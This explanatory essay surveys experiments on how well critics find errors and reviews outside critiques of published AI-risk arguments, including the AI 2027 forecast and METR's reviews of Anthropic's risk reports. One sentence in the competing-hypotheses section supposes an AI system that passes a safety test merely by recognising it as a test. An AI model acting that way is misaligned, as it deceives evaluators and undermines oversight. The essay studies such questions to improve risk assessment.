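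Anyone who acts on such a range still has to choose a point within it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers also had no large statistical trials to support their warnings. NASA had to use rough estimates to decide whether to launch or wait. A regulator who sees a range from zero to 1% must likewise choose between approving a system and delaying it.

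## Experiments on how well critics find errors

Outside critics have found real mistakes in published forecasts about AI, but nobody knows what share they found, because nobody knows the total. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a known number of errors. They have mostly done this to study peer review, in which a journal asks specialists to read a paper and advise on whether to publish it.

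### Planted errors in medical papers

In a study published in 1998, William Baxt and colleagues sent a fictitious paper about a migraine drug, containing ten major errors, to the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal. The 203 people who reviewed it found about a third of the errors on average, and 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. A reader of an argument about AI would especially want to catch that kind of error.

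In the same year Fiona Godlee of the *British Medical Journal* (*BMJ*) and two colleagues published a similar trial. They took a paper the journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 replied. On average the reviewers commented on two of the eight. Smith (1997), then the journal's editor, reported in *Peer review* that nobody spotted more than five and 16% spotted none. Neither hiding the authors' names from the reviewers nor asking the reviewers to sign their reports made a difference to how many weaknesses they found.

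The largest trial also tested whether training helps. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) inserted nine major errors into each of three published papers and sent the papers, months apart, to about 600 *BMJ* reviewers. After the first paper, some reviewers attended a one-day workshop, some got a package to study at home, and the rest got no training.

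Before any training, the reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine errors. On the second paper, the home-study group found 3.14 and the workshop group 2.96, while the untrained group found 2.13. On the third paper the gaps were smaller, and after adjusting for the reviewers' earlier scores, the researchers could no longer rule out chance. Most people who attended the workshop had expected it to improve their reviews. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023) found only one trial of training that counted errors, apparently this one, and rated its evidence low-certainty.

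These counts may understate what the reviewers noticed. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care who reviewed for the *BMJ*, recalled listing three fatal flaws and offering to look for more if the editors wanted, but they never asked. A reviewer who has found enough to reject a paper has little reason to continue, and Schroter and colleagues acknowledged that some may have stopped early.

Stopping early can't be the whole explanation. Reviewers who did not reject a paper had the least reason to stop, yet Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) report in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* that they found fewer errors than those who did reject. In Baxt's study, reviewers who recommended accepting the fake paper had likewise found only 17% of its major errors, compared with 39% for those who recommended rejecting it.

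Some reviewers were also much better than others, or at least more thorough. *Keep calm and carry on* reports a standard deviation of 1.9 in the number of errors found on the first paper. It would have been at most 1.4 if the reviewers had been equally good and differed only by luck. An author with time to find only one critic may therefore gain more from choosing that person well than from training them for a day.

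### How many critics it takes

Suppose each reviewer has a 30% chance of finding a given error, independently of the others. The chance that five reviewers all miss it is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. An argument with six such errors would probably still have at least one left after five people had read it.

The true figure is probably worse, because people with the same training tend to notice the same things. Suppose instead that half of the errors are easy and half are hard, and that each reviewer has a 50% chance of finding each easy error and a 10% chance of finding each hard one. Each reviewer still finds 30% of the errors on average, but extra reviewers mostly find the easy ones again.

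| Number of reviewers | Errors missed if all are equally hard | Errors missed if half are easy and half hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 34% | 43% |
| 5 | 17% | 31% |
| 10 | 3% | 17% |

The medical reviewers' results are closer to the last column. Over 60% of those who rejected a paper had noticed its biased method of assigning patients to groups, a standard fault that medical researchers learn to look for. Schroter and colleagues warn editors that reviewers are especially likely to miss errors about a study's context. Language models have the same problem. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a panel of nine AI judges that shared so many errors that it was worth about two independent votes.

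Critics with a different background can help a lot if they easily find errors that the others find hard to spot. Suppose that three of the five reviewers are AI researchers and two are economists, and that the errors easy for one profession to find are hard for the other. The five would then miss 14% of the errors, compared with 31% for five AI researchers. In practice, some errors may be hard for both professions, so 14% is optimistic.

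All of these figures rest on a detection rate from medical papers, and the rate for arguments about AI could be higher or lower. It could be higher because a critic may spend weeks on an argument that interests them, while the *BMJ*'s reviewers were unpaid volunteers reading papers outside their own specialty. But medicine has agreed rules for running a trial, so its reviewers know what to look for. Hidden errors have also got past the author and ordinary readers, unlike the errors planted in the medical papers.

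### Reading one's own argument as a stranger's

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, tested whether people judge an argument better when they think someone else wrote it. They gave 237 online participants five syllogisms, each with one premise left unstated. The participants chose an answer to each and wrote their reasons. They then saw the problems again, each with an answer and reasons that supposedly came from another participant, and could change their answers.

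On one problem, the researchers switched the answers. They told each participant that they had given a different answer, and presented the participant's real answer and reasons as another person's. About half of the participants said afterwards that they had noticed the switch, and the researchers excluded their results. Of the rest, 56% rejected their own argument. They were fairly discriminating, rejecting 66% of their arguments for wrong answers and 41% of those for right ones.

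A second experiment with 174 people gave similar results, 69% and 43%. These participants had first answered quickly, then written an argument for their answer with the chance to change it. Writing the argument hardly helped, and they became useful critics of their own reasoning only when they thought it was someone else's. While writing, they changed 17% of their wrong answers and 13% of their right ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

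Participants in these experiments also believed that they had given a different answer, so they were judging arguments they disagreed with. The results therefore don't show that any stranger makes a good critic. Trouche and colleagues think disagreement matters most, because people examine an argument more carefully when they reject its conclusion. A trial summarised in EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) is consistent with this. In the trial, 210 reviewers each received one of two versions of a paper that differed only in how they described the main finding. Reviewers found more errors in the version that reported no difference between treatments than in the one that reported a positive result.

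A stranger who is already worried about AI may therefore judge an argument that AI will be catastrophic nearly as leniently as its author would. Such an argument needs a critic who finds its conclusion hard to believe, and so does a reassuring one.

Such critics will also object to a lot of sound reasoning. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, of which 20 are faulty, and a critic rejects steps at about the rates in these experiments. The critic will reject around 14 of the faulty steps and 34 of the good ones, so fewer than a third of the objections will be right. The author should treat the objections as places to check, and judge each objection by the reason the critic gives.

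### Assigned and sincere dissent

If nobody in a group disagrees with its proposal, the group can ask someone to argue against it anyway, which is called devil's advocacy. In dialectical inquiry, that person also defends an alternative.

Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis combined experiments on devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry. Devil's advocacy led to better decisions than advice from a single expert, but dialectical inquiry did not clearly do so, and neither method clearly beat the other. In an experiment from the same period, middle managers made better decisions with either method than when they aimed for consensus, but they were less willing to accept the result. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared the two methods in 25 groups working on a complex planning task. The groups with a devil's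 advocate produced better assumptions but took longer.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth argues that pretended dissent is a poor substitute for sincere dissent. She describes her first test of this in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Four people sat at a table, separated by partitions, and used computers to discuss how much compensation an injured person should get. All the participants favoured a low sum. The experimenters had secretly written the messages that each person saw from the others. Some participants saw one group member argue sincerely for a high sum, while others saw identical arguments from someone the experimenter had asked to play devil's advocate.

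The participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate came up with more thoughts in favour of their original view.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, repeated the comparison with a management problem and counted the solutions people proposed afterwards. People proposed more and better solutions after hearing a sincere dissenter than after hearing any of three kinds of devil's advocate, including one who was known to believe what she was arguing. That advocate used the same words as the sincere dissenter and held the same opinion, so the experimenter's request that she play the role was apparently enough to remove the benefit.

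These experiments measured how an objection affects the people who hear it. Because the scripts were identical, the experiments could not measure whether sincere critics think of better objections than assigned ones, which is what an author looking for errors most needs to know. A devil's advocate who finds a real gap is useful to anyone willing to check it, even if the rest of the group becomes more stubborn. Still, the results are a reason not to treat an internal red team, assigned to attack an argument, as a replacement for people who think the argument is wrong.

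### Discussing logic problems in groups

Group discussion has produced much larger improvements on problems with a definite answer. The best-known example is a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, in which four cards show A, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many choose A and 4. The right answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but no letter behind the 4 could break it.

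In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil reported that 9% of students solved a version of this puzzle alone, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. If a group could succeed only when at least one member would have solved the puzzle alone, about 40% of the groups would have succeeded, so the groups did not simply adopt the answer of their cleverest member. Later experiments found smaller but still large gains, from 9% to 50% in one and from 20% to 63% in another.

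This is probably partly because people can recognise the right answer once someone explains it. Some faults in arguments about AI are similar. Once someone explains why a step is circular, or how a word has changed its meaning, a group should be able to agree on the fault. Discussion seems less likely to settle whether training will give AI systems long-term goals, because no simple check can end the dispute.

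### Premortems and competing hypotheses

The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the premortem, in which planners imagine that their plan has failed and explain why. Klein wrote in 2007 that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. He cited a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, which does not support a claim that strong. They compared the explanations people gave for events that were certain or uncertain, and in the past or the future. People wrote longer explanations and mentioned more specific incidents when the event was certain. Whether the event was in the past or the future made little difference, and nobody scored the reasons as right or wrong.

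Beth Veinott, Klein and a colleague tested the premortem on a plan for handling a flu epidemic at a university. It lowered people's confidence in the plan more than other methods did, such as listing the plan's disadvantages. That may help correct planners' overconfidence, but lower confidence alone doesn't show where a plan's flaw is.

Intelligence agencies use a more elaborate method, analysis of competing hypotheses, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed. The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, marks which evidence conflicts with which explanation, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. Suppose an AI system would behave well in a safety test whether it was safe or had merely recognised the test. Its good behaviour then conflicts with neither explanation, so the result shouldn't reassure anyone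 much.

Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel reported a test of the method in 2019. They randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use it or not on a problem for which they could calculate the right probabilities. The analysts who had learned the method skipped some of its steps. The evidence that it reduced their bias towards a favoured explanation was mixed, and it may have made their judgments less consistent and less accurate. In an earlier experiment, Paul Lehner and colleagues found that the method reduced this bias in people without experience of intelligence work, but not in experienced analysts.

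### The experiment nobody has run

Only the peer-review trials counted the errors that critics found in a whole document. Trouche's experiments and the card puzzles scored answers to short logic problems, the intelligence test scored judgments of probability, and the other studies measured decisions, ideas, explanations or confidence. No one appears to have planted flaws in a long informal argument and compared how many of them critics find when they work alone, discuss the argument with others, act as devil's advocates or do a premortem first.

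Such an experiment would be fairly cheap to run. Researchers could take an essay about AI risk, plant a dozen flaws in it and randomly assign critics to each method. They should remove some steps as well as add false ones, because omissions may be the hardest flaws to find. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers, and the seven that no AI reviewer caught were all omissions.

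The researchers would also need to count mistaken objections, which the peer-review trials did not report. A critic who objects to every paragraph will find all the planted flaws without helping the author. This count would be the hardest part, because an essay about AI risk already contains errors besides the planted ones, and an objection that looks mistaken might point to one of them.

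## What outside critics found in published AI arguments

Nobody planted the errors in the real arguments about AI, so there is no known total to compare with the number critics find. But a few critics have published their findings, and in most cases the authors replied.

### Garfinkel and the classic arguments

In the 2010s, most people who worried about advanced AI had learned the argument for its risks from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's essays. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, examined that argument in a 2018 talk and a long interview in 2020. He worked on AI policy and thought the subject important, but he doubted several steps in the argument.

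The first was the classic story's sudden jump, in which one project goes from fairly weak AI to an overwhelmingly capable system too quickly for anyone to practise on systems in between. Garfinkel thought gradual progress was more likely, which would give people a series of weaker systems to learn from.

He also questioned the idea that designers add a goal to a finished mind as a separate part. In machine learning, the same training shapes what a system can do and what it tries to do. If a household robot smashes vases while it cleans, its makers will think it cleans badly and keep training it, rather than conclude that they have built a superb cleaner with the wrong goal.

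Finally, he doubted the step from "most possible goals would make a capable agent dangerous" to "the agents people build will probably be dangerous". Most ways of setting the windows on an aeroplane leave at least one open, but nobody sets them at random. Thorstad later made a similar objection to Turner's theorems.

Garfinkel was also struck by how little detailed criticism existed. Many people had dismissed the classic arguments, but few sceptics had gone through them point by point and said which step failed.

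Some defenders replied that claims he criticised were not in the texts. Both sides could be right. A critic who supplies an unstated premise may be exposing a gap in the argument or inventing a weaker one, and it is hard to tell which when the original is several hundred pages of prose.

Garfinkel still wanted more work on the risk and did not conclude that it was negligible. The written case for it did change, and Carlsmith's six premises, published a year after the interview, don't include a sudden jump. AI has since improved through a long series of models, much as Garfinkel expected, but that supports only his first objection.

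### The AI 2027 forecast

In April 2025 a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks. A supporting document by Eli Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic and others forecast when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any programming job the company's best engineers can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

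A computational physicist who writes as titotal had been ignoring all this and waiting for the predictions to fail. But the story kept spreading, so titotal spent some spare time examining the forecast's roughly 300 lines of code. The resulting critique, published in June 2025, was almost as long as the forecast's write-up. Lifland reviewed it for factual errors, although he disagreed with much of it.

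#### A curve that reaches infinity

The forecast builds on METR's measurements of AI "time horizons". A system's 80% time horizon is the length of task it can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In early 2025 the longest horizon was about 15 minutes. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about a month and a half, and Lifland thought ten years.

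If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, its growth is exponential. The forecasters gave a little under half of their probability to something faster, a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second about 4.1 and the third about 3.6. The time needed for *n* doublings is then:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

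This never reaches 45 months, however many doublings there are. So the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its starting length. The table compares the two kinds of growth. It leaves out the model's other adjustments and counts a year of work as 2,000 hours.

| Starting horizon | Target | Doublings needed | Time if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Time if each is 10% shorter |
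|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months of work | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years of work | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months of work | 45.8 | 206 months | 45 months |

A Reddit user ran the published simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, which would describe a system that can do nothing. The median date for a superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026.

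The forecasters replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because how easily a system improves depends on how capable it already is. That is a fair defence of the curve, but the answer still depends heavily on the 10%, which was a guess, though the original model included no uncertainty about it. At 15% the horizon becomes infinite after 30 months, and at 8% after 56.

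titotal also examined the reasons for expecting faster-than-exponential growth, and found that one of them backfired. The forecasters had pointed out that companies used to hold back a finished model for months but now release it quickly. Suppose one model waits seven months and the next waits one. If they come out a year apart, the company finished them 18 months apart, so progress was slower than the release dates suggest. The forecasters withdrew the argument.

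Another disagreement came from two meanings of "time horizon". titotal found an infinite horizon absurd, since it seems to require completing a task that would take a person forever. The forecasters meant the task length at which a system's success rate drops below that of people. A system that is better than people at tasks of every length has no such point, so they expected its horizon to be infinite. Their argument is more reasonable on that reading, but it is little help in predicting how soon the growth should speed up.

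#### The graph and the model

The *AI 2027* website had a graph of METR's data with a steeply rising curve drawn through it. Kokotajlo and the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote the story's text, later posted versions of the graph, with new AI systems added, as early evidence for their prediction.

titotal found that the curve hadn't come from the model. According to the caption, each doubling got 15% easier, whereas the model used 10%. The original graph also left out METR's two earliest data points and put another at 30 minutes instead of 15. Lifland compared the curve with actual runs of the simulation and agreed that it wasn't representative.

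The group later found a bug in the code that drew the curve. The faulty line was higher in 2025 than a typical run of the model, so a new system that landed on the line had done better than the model predicted. The group therefore argued that the mistake had understated its case. That may be true of those few systems, but people who compared new results with the graph were not testing the model's actual forecast.

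#### Running the model backwards

titotal's most productive check was to run the model into the past, where its output could be compared with what had happened. The model assumed that AI was already speeding up AI research by a factor of about 1.1, and that this would rise to 8.5 (in Lifland's version) by the time of the superhuman coder. Run backwards, it implied that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had added between 3% and 30%.

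The group traced the discrepancy to a bug. For the point halfway to the superhuman coder, the code used the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, which is about 3.1. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of only the gains, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add the 1 back, which gives about 1.9. Fixing this bug alone made the median date nine months later.

The critic, titotal, also made mistakes. The group's second forecasting method began with a curve fitted to scores on a test of AI research skill, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. titotal called the write-up's description of this a falsehood, then withdrew the word and apologised because a table in the write-up did give those dates. The group agreed that the text was unclear and changed it.

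#### Bounties and a later date

The group had offered to pay for error reports, and gave $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. Lifland, speaking also for Kokotajlo, first responded that the critique would not significantly move their overall median. He later edited his response to admit that the critique might.

In a longer reply months later, the group calculated the combined effect of fixing the problems the two critics had found and making a few smaller improvements of its own. In the simpler of the two methods, with Lifland's inputs, the median date for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of having one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

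The group still disagreed with titotal's verdict that the model was bad. It said it had never asked anyone to trust the model completely, and that without it, people who have to plan around AI would be relying on intuition alone. titotal didn't object to rough models as an exercise, but knew of people who were basing life decisions on this one. To show how little could be concluded from the data, titotal drew six defensible fits to it, including one that reached a superhuman coder within a year and one that never did. The group said it liked the section with these curves.

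The next version, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier models, in large part because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. The group had decided to drop the test of research skill, which titotal had called pointless. But it kept the accelerating curve that titotal criticised most, and said it should have given that kind of growth more weight from the start.

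### What a panel of experts had been asked

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts about AI. In 2025 it described three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate or rapid progress. It asked the experts to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. Its report presented these predicted percentages as the probabilities that experts gave to the scenarios.

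Outside readers noticed that the share of votes a person expects an outcome to get can differ from the probability they give that outcome. Suppose Dana thinks there is a 25% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel will call it rapid, and that otherwise nobody will. She expects rapid progress to get 25% of the votes on average, so she answers 25%. Emil is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid anyway. He also answers 25%, although he thinks rapid progress has no chance.

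The institute accepted the point and corrected its description of the results. The experts' answers were unaffected, but they did not show how likely the experts thought rapid progress was. A reader could find this error without any knowledge of AI by comparing the question with the sentence that reported the answers.

### METR and Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's written arguments that its models pose little risk. One, in a February 2026 report, was that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but thought the report failed to establish it.

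Much of METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concerns a survey of 16 staff, which was the main support for the February argument. Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". That mistake is embarrassing but probably minor, and the small sample was a bigger problem. If 15 randomly chosen people all say no, the true share who would say yes could still be as high as 18% (at 95% confidence), and a sixteenth "no" would only lower that to 17%.

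METR also found that the argument considered whether AI could automate research completely, but overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research, and add to the danger, well before then. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

#### A number close to the threshold

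By August the conclusion was much closer to a dividing line, the threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises this threshold as two conditions. Progress must be, or be expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI is the reason.

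The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) put the speed-up below two. According to Brinsa, METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This is consistent with METR's view that the July models might already have crossed the threshold.

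METR had much better access than most outside critics get. Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave it test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers, but METR did not try the unreleased models itself. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on the same day as its review of the August report. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

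#### What readers could not check

Readers can examine part of the case for that estimate. Anthropic's scores on an index that combines many tests had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

But METR had other reasons for its conclusion, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the redactions covered the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which matters a lot to whether the acceleration will continue. METR did provide a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

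Readers can learn that a piece of redacted evidence existed, but they can't judge whether METR interpreted it correctly. This is a serious limitation because METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. titotal could find the symptoms of a bug in *AI 2027* because anyone could download and run the code. If METR made a comparable mistake with Anthropic's private data, only METR and Anthropic could find it.

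Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made its work harder to check. Anthropic had just told investors that it might soon meet the threshold. It said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had done so, based on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. This doesn't prove that the August report was wrong, since the company had newer models by November.

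### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

Two funders offered money for criticism of their own views. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for arguments that substantially changed its estimates about AI. One estimate was a 15% chance of catastrophe from loss of control if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. FTX collapsed in November and the fund's staff resigned, so nobody learned whether the offer would have produced such arguments.

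Open Philanthropy, which had published Carlsmith's report, ran a similar contest in 2023 and divided $225,000 among six essays. One of the two top prizes went to an essay on interest rates. Its argument was that if investors expected AI to bring either enormous growth or human extinction soon, they would have less reason to save, and long-term rates should be high. Rates were not especially high, so either the markets were wrong or such AI was not close. The other top prize went to Quintin Pope, who argued that human evolution is no evidence that AI abilities will suddenly grow beyond people's control.

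Most of the winners argued that advanced AI was less risky or would arrive later than many people in the field expected. But the judges said they didn't endorse every argument and had sometimes liked an essay for its clear reasoning even though they rejected its conclusion. Open Philanthropy did not announce any changes to its estimates.

The *AI 2027* group paid $1,000 in bounties and ended up moving one of its median dates by more than two years. That comparison overstates the advantage of bounties, because a programmer can fix a bug and read off the new answer, while a funder's view of AI rests on dozens of considerations that nobody has written into a formula. The funder's judges also had to decide whether an argument was good, which is much vaguer than whether code does what its author intended. Still, a funder who wants to know about mistakes could publish one specific argument and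 pay for each error found in it.

### Who checks, and how much their corrections change

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has said he sees holes in other people's arguments more easily than in his own. Unless his own arguments are unusually good, he should expect them to have about as many holes. The *AI 2027* group also missed errors in its own work. It said hundreds of people, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had reviewed its text before publication, but the bugs in the forecast remained until someone with no stake in it ran the model backwards.

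Thorough checking required either a job that allowed it or a strong personal reason. Garfinkel worked on AI policy, and METR's staff spent months on Anthropic's data as part of their jobs. titotal had no such job and no expertise in AI, but was annoyed enough by the forecast's popularity to spend a lot of free time checking it. If the argument had been obscure, it might have contained the same bugs and nobody would have checked it. Carlsmith's report got useful professional reviews because Open Philanthropy had asked the reviewers to read it.

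Checkers are also seldom neutral, which affects what they look for. titotal set out to examine a forecast that seemed too early, and most of the faults titotal found had made the date too early. A reader who thought the forecast was too late might have found different faults. There is a hint of this in the longer reply, where the group corrected the bugs titotal had found and then decided that it had given too little weight to accelerating growth.

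The conclusions did not depend on most of the errors that critics found. Moving a data point from 30 minutes to 15 did not affect the *AI 2027* simulation, and one uncounted survey answer made little difference to Anthropic's case. The error in the speed-up calculation was important because it accounted for nine months of the shift in the median date. The panel's mistake mattered only to people who had taken the reported percentages as probabilities. Garfinkel objected to central steps of the classic arguments, but other people argued for the same conclusion without some of those steps.

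Some conclusions survived criticism partly because they were vague. The *AI 2027* group maintained that a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility, which would be true if the probability were 55% or 30%, but it is unclear whether it would be true at 10%. Lifland estimated that people who were confident there was no built-in acceleration, but accepted his other assumptions, should still give it more than 10%. If the group had said in advance how low the probability would have to be to change its mind, readers could have judged whether the critique had succeeded. Anthropic's threshold was much less vague, so it could matter whether a number was 1.97 or 2.

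Correcting an argument doesn't always bring its conclusion closer to the truth. The group's 2025 model predicted a later date than the original, partly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less. In November 2026, METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, and judged that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Mowshowitz thinks this puts events several months ahead of the *AI 2027* story. The bugs titotal helped uncover were real, and fixing them was right given what anyone knew in 2025, but the original forecast may turn out to have been closer.

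## Adversarial collaboration between people who disagree about AI risk

Nobody in the *AI 2027* dispute had said beforehand what the critique would have to show to succeed, so readers could not tell whether it had. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree settle that question first. They design a study together, write down what each expects, and publish the results jointly.

### A second look at Linda

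Daniel Kahneman and his critic Ralph Hertwig tried adversarial collaboration on the Linda problem in *Do frequency representations eliminate conjunction effects*. When one group estimates the number of bank tellers and another estimates the number of feminist bank tellers, the second group tends to give the higher number. Kahneman attributed this to resemblance, while Hertwig thought some people misread "and" as including everyone in either group, as it does in "We invited friends and colleagues". Someone who read "bank tellers and active feminists" that way would be right to give a higher number.

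Hertwig already had some evidence from students in Munich. One group estimated that 132 of 1,000 women like Linda were bank tellers, while another estimated that 337 were "bank tellers and active feminists". A third group, asked about "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement", estimated only 125. Kahneman objected that "who are" steers people towards the right reading. The two agreed to test another wording, "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement". Hertwig predicted that the bias would vanish with this wording, and Kahneman expected it to remain. The psychologist Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter and collected the data.

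In the first experiment, each participant estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fitted one description and how many were high school teachers. Each side could then propose one more experiment. Hertwig dropped the question about teachers. Kahneman used five extra categories and had participants rank all six before estimating.

| Average estimate out of 100 | One extra category | None (Hertwig's design) | Five (Kahneman's design) |
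|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Both, joined by "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Both, joined by "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

With the new wording, Kahneman's prediction held in the first and last experiments and Hertwig's held in the middle one. Neither had expected a question about teachers to matter. They came to agree that the extra categories encourage the bias by leading people to make comparisons. Hertwig accepted that misreading "and" was only one cause, and Kahneman accepted that people sometimes override resemblance.

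Hertwig and Kahneman still disagreed about how to interpret the results, so they wrote separate discussions. Hertwig pointed out that Kahneman's five extra categories had lowered the estimate for bank tellers but barely changed the one for "and are", which suggested that a researcher could create or remove the bias by choosing different categories. Kahneman thought misreading had played no part in any of the three experiments. In a later replication by Chandrashekar and colleagues, clearer wording made no difference, which favours Kahneman on that point.

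The article ends with advice for other opponents. Each side should name results that would change its mind at least a little, and the arbiter should record these so that nobody misremembers them. The arbiter should also control the data and be free to publish with one side if the other stops cooperating. The three had presented the method as new, but in their *Erratum* (2001) they apologised to Edwin Locke, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, who had used it in 1988 in a dispute about goal setting.

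### How often opponents change their minds

For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) contacted 87 researchers from 18 adversarial collaborations. They heard back from 29, who had worked on 13 of the projects. About 34% of these respondents reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. One said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider".

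No participant said the results had favoured the other side more, and five complained that their opponent had not changed their views enough. Some of these opponents may have been stubborn, but an arbiter of several projects thought the results so far had not justified a complete change of mind, because both sides had usually exaggerated a little. Most participants found the work harder than an ordinary project but thought the finished study was better, and 27 of the 29 would consider doing it again.

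These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied, and Isch and colleagues relied on what people said about their own beliefs. The scientists could also run an experiment on the point in dispute, whereas no experiment can show whether AI will have destroyed humanity by 2100. People who disagree about that have to look for earlier events that would change their estimates, and then wait to see whether those events happen.

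### Eight weeks of argument about AI

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters estimated the risk of various disasters and had incentives to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For any AI catastrophe, including extinction, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Neither group persuaded the other much.

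Some readers weren't surprised. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk before, and that some of the "AI experts" might be people who made robot arms. Others complained that there was less discussion as the tournament went on.

The institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive study in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and a shorter account, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, had recommended some of them.

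The sceptics read a series of essays arguing for concern and questioned outside experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their estimates. The two groups and the organisers suggested about 250 possible cruxes, and the organisers turned the best into forecasting questions. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this work, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

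| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The definition of catastrophe covered only extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million, or its economy below a trillion dollars a year, for a million years. It excluded a world in which machines took over but left many people alive and prosperous, although Carlsmith's argument is about that loss of control. One concerned participant lowered their estimate from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to takeovers that people survive, so part of the fall in the estimates may not reflect more optimism about whether humans will stay in control.

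Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six attributed the change to politicians and the public paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release that spring, rather than to anything a sceptic had said. Five sceptics raised their estimates for reasons other than a typing mistake, and four lowered theirs.

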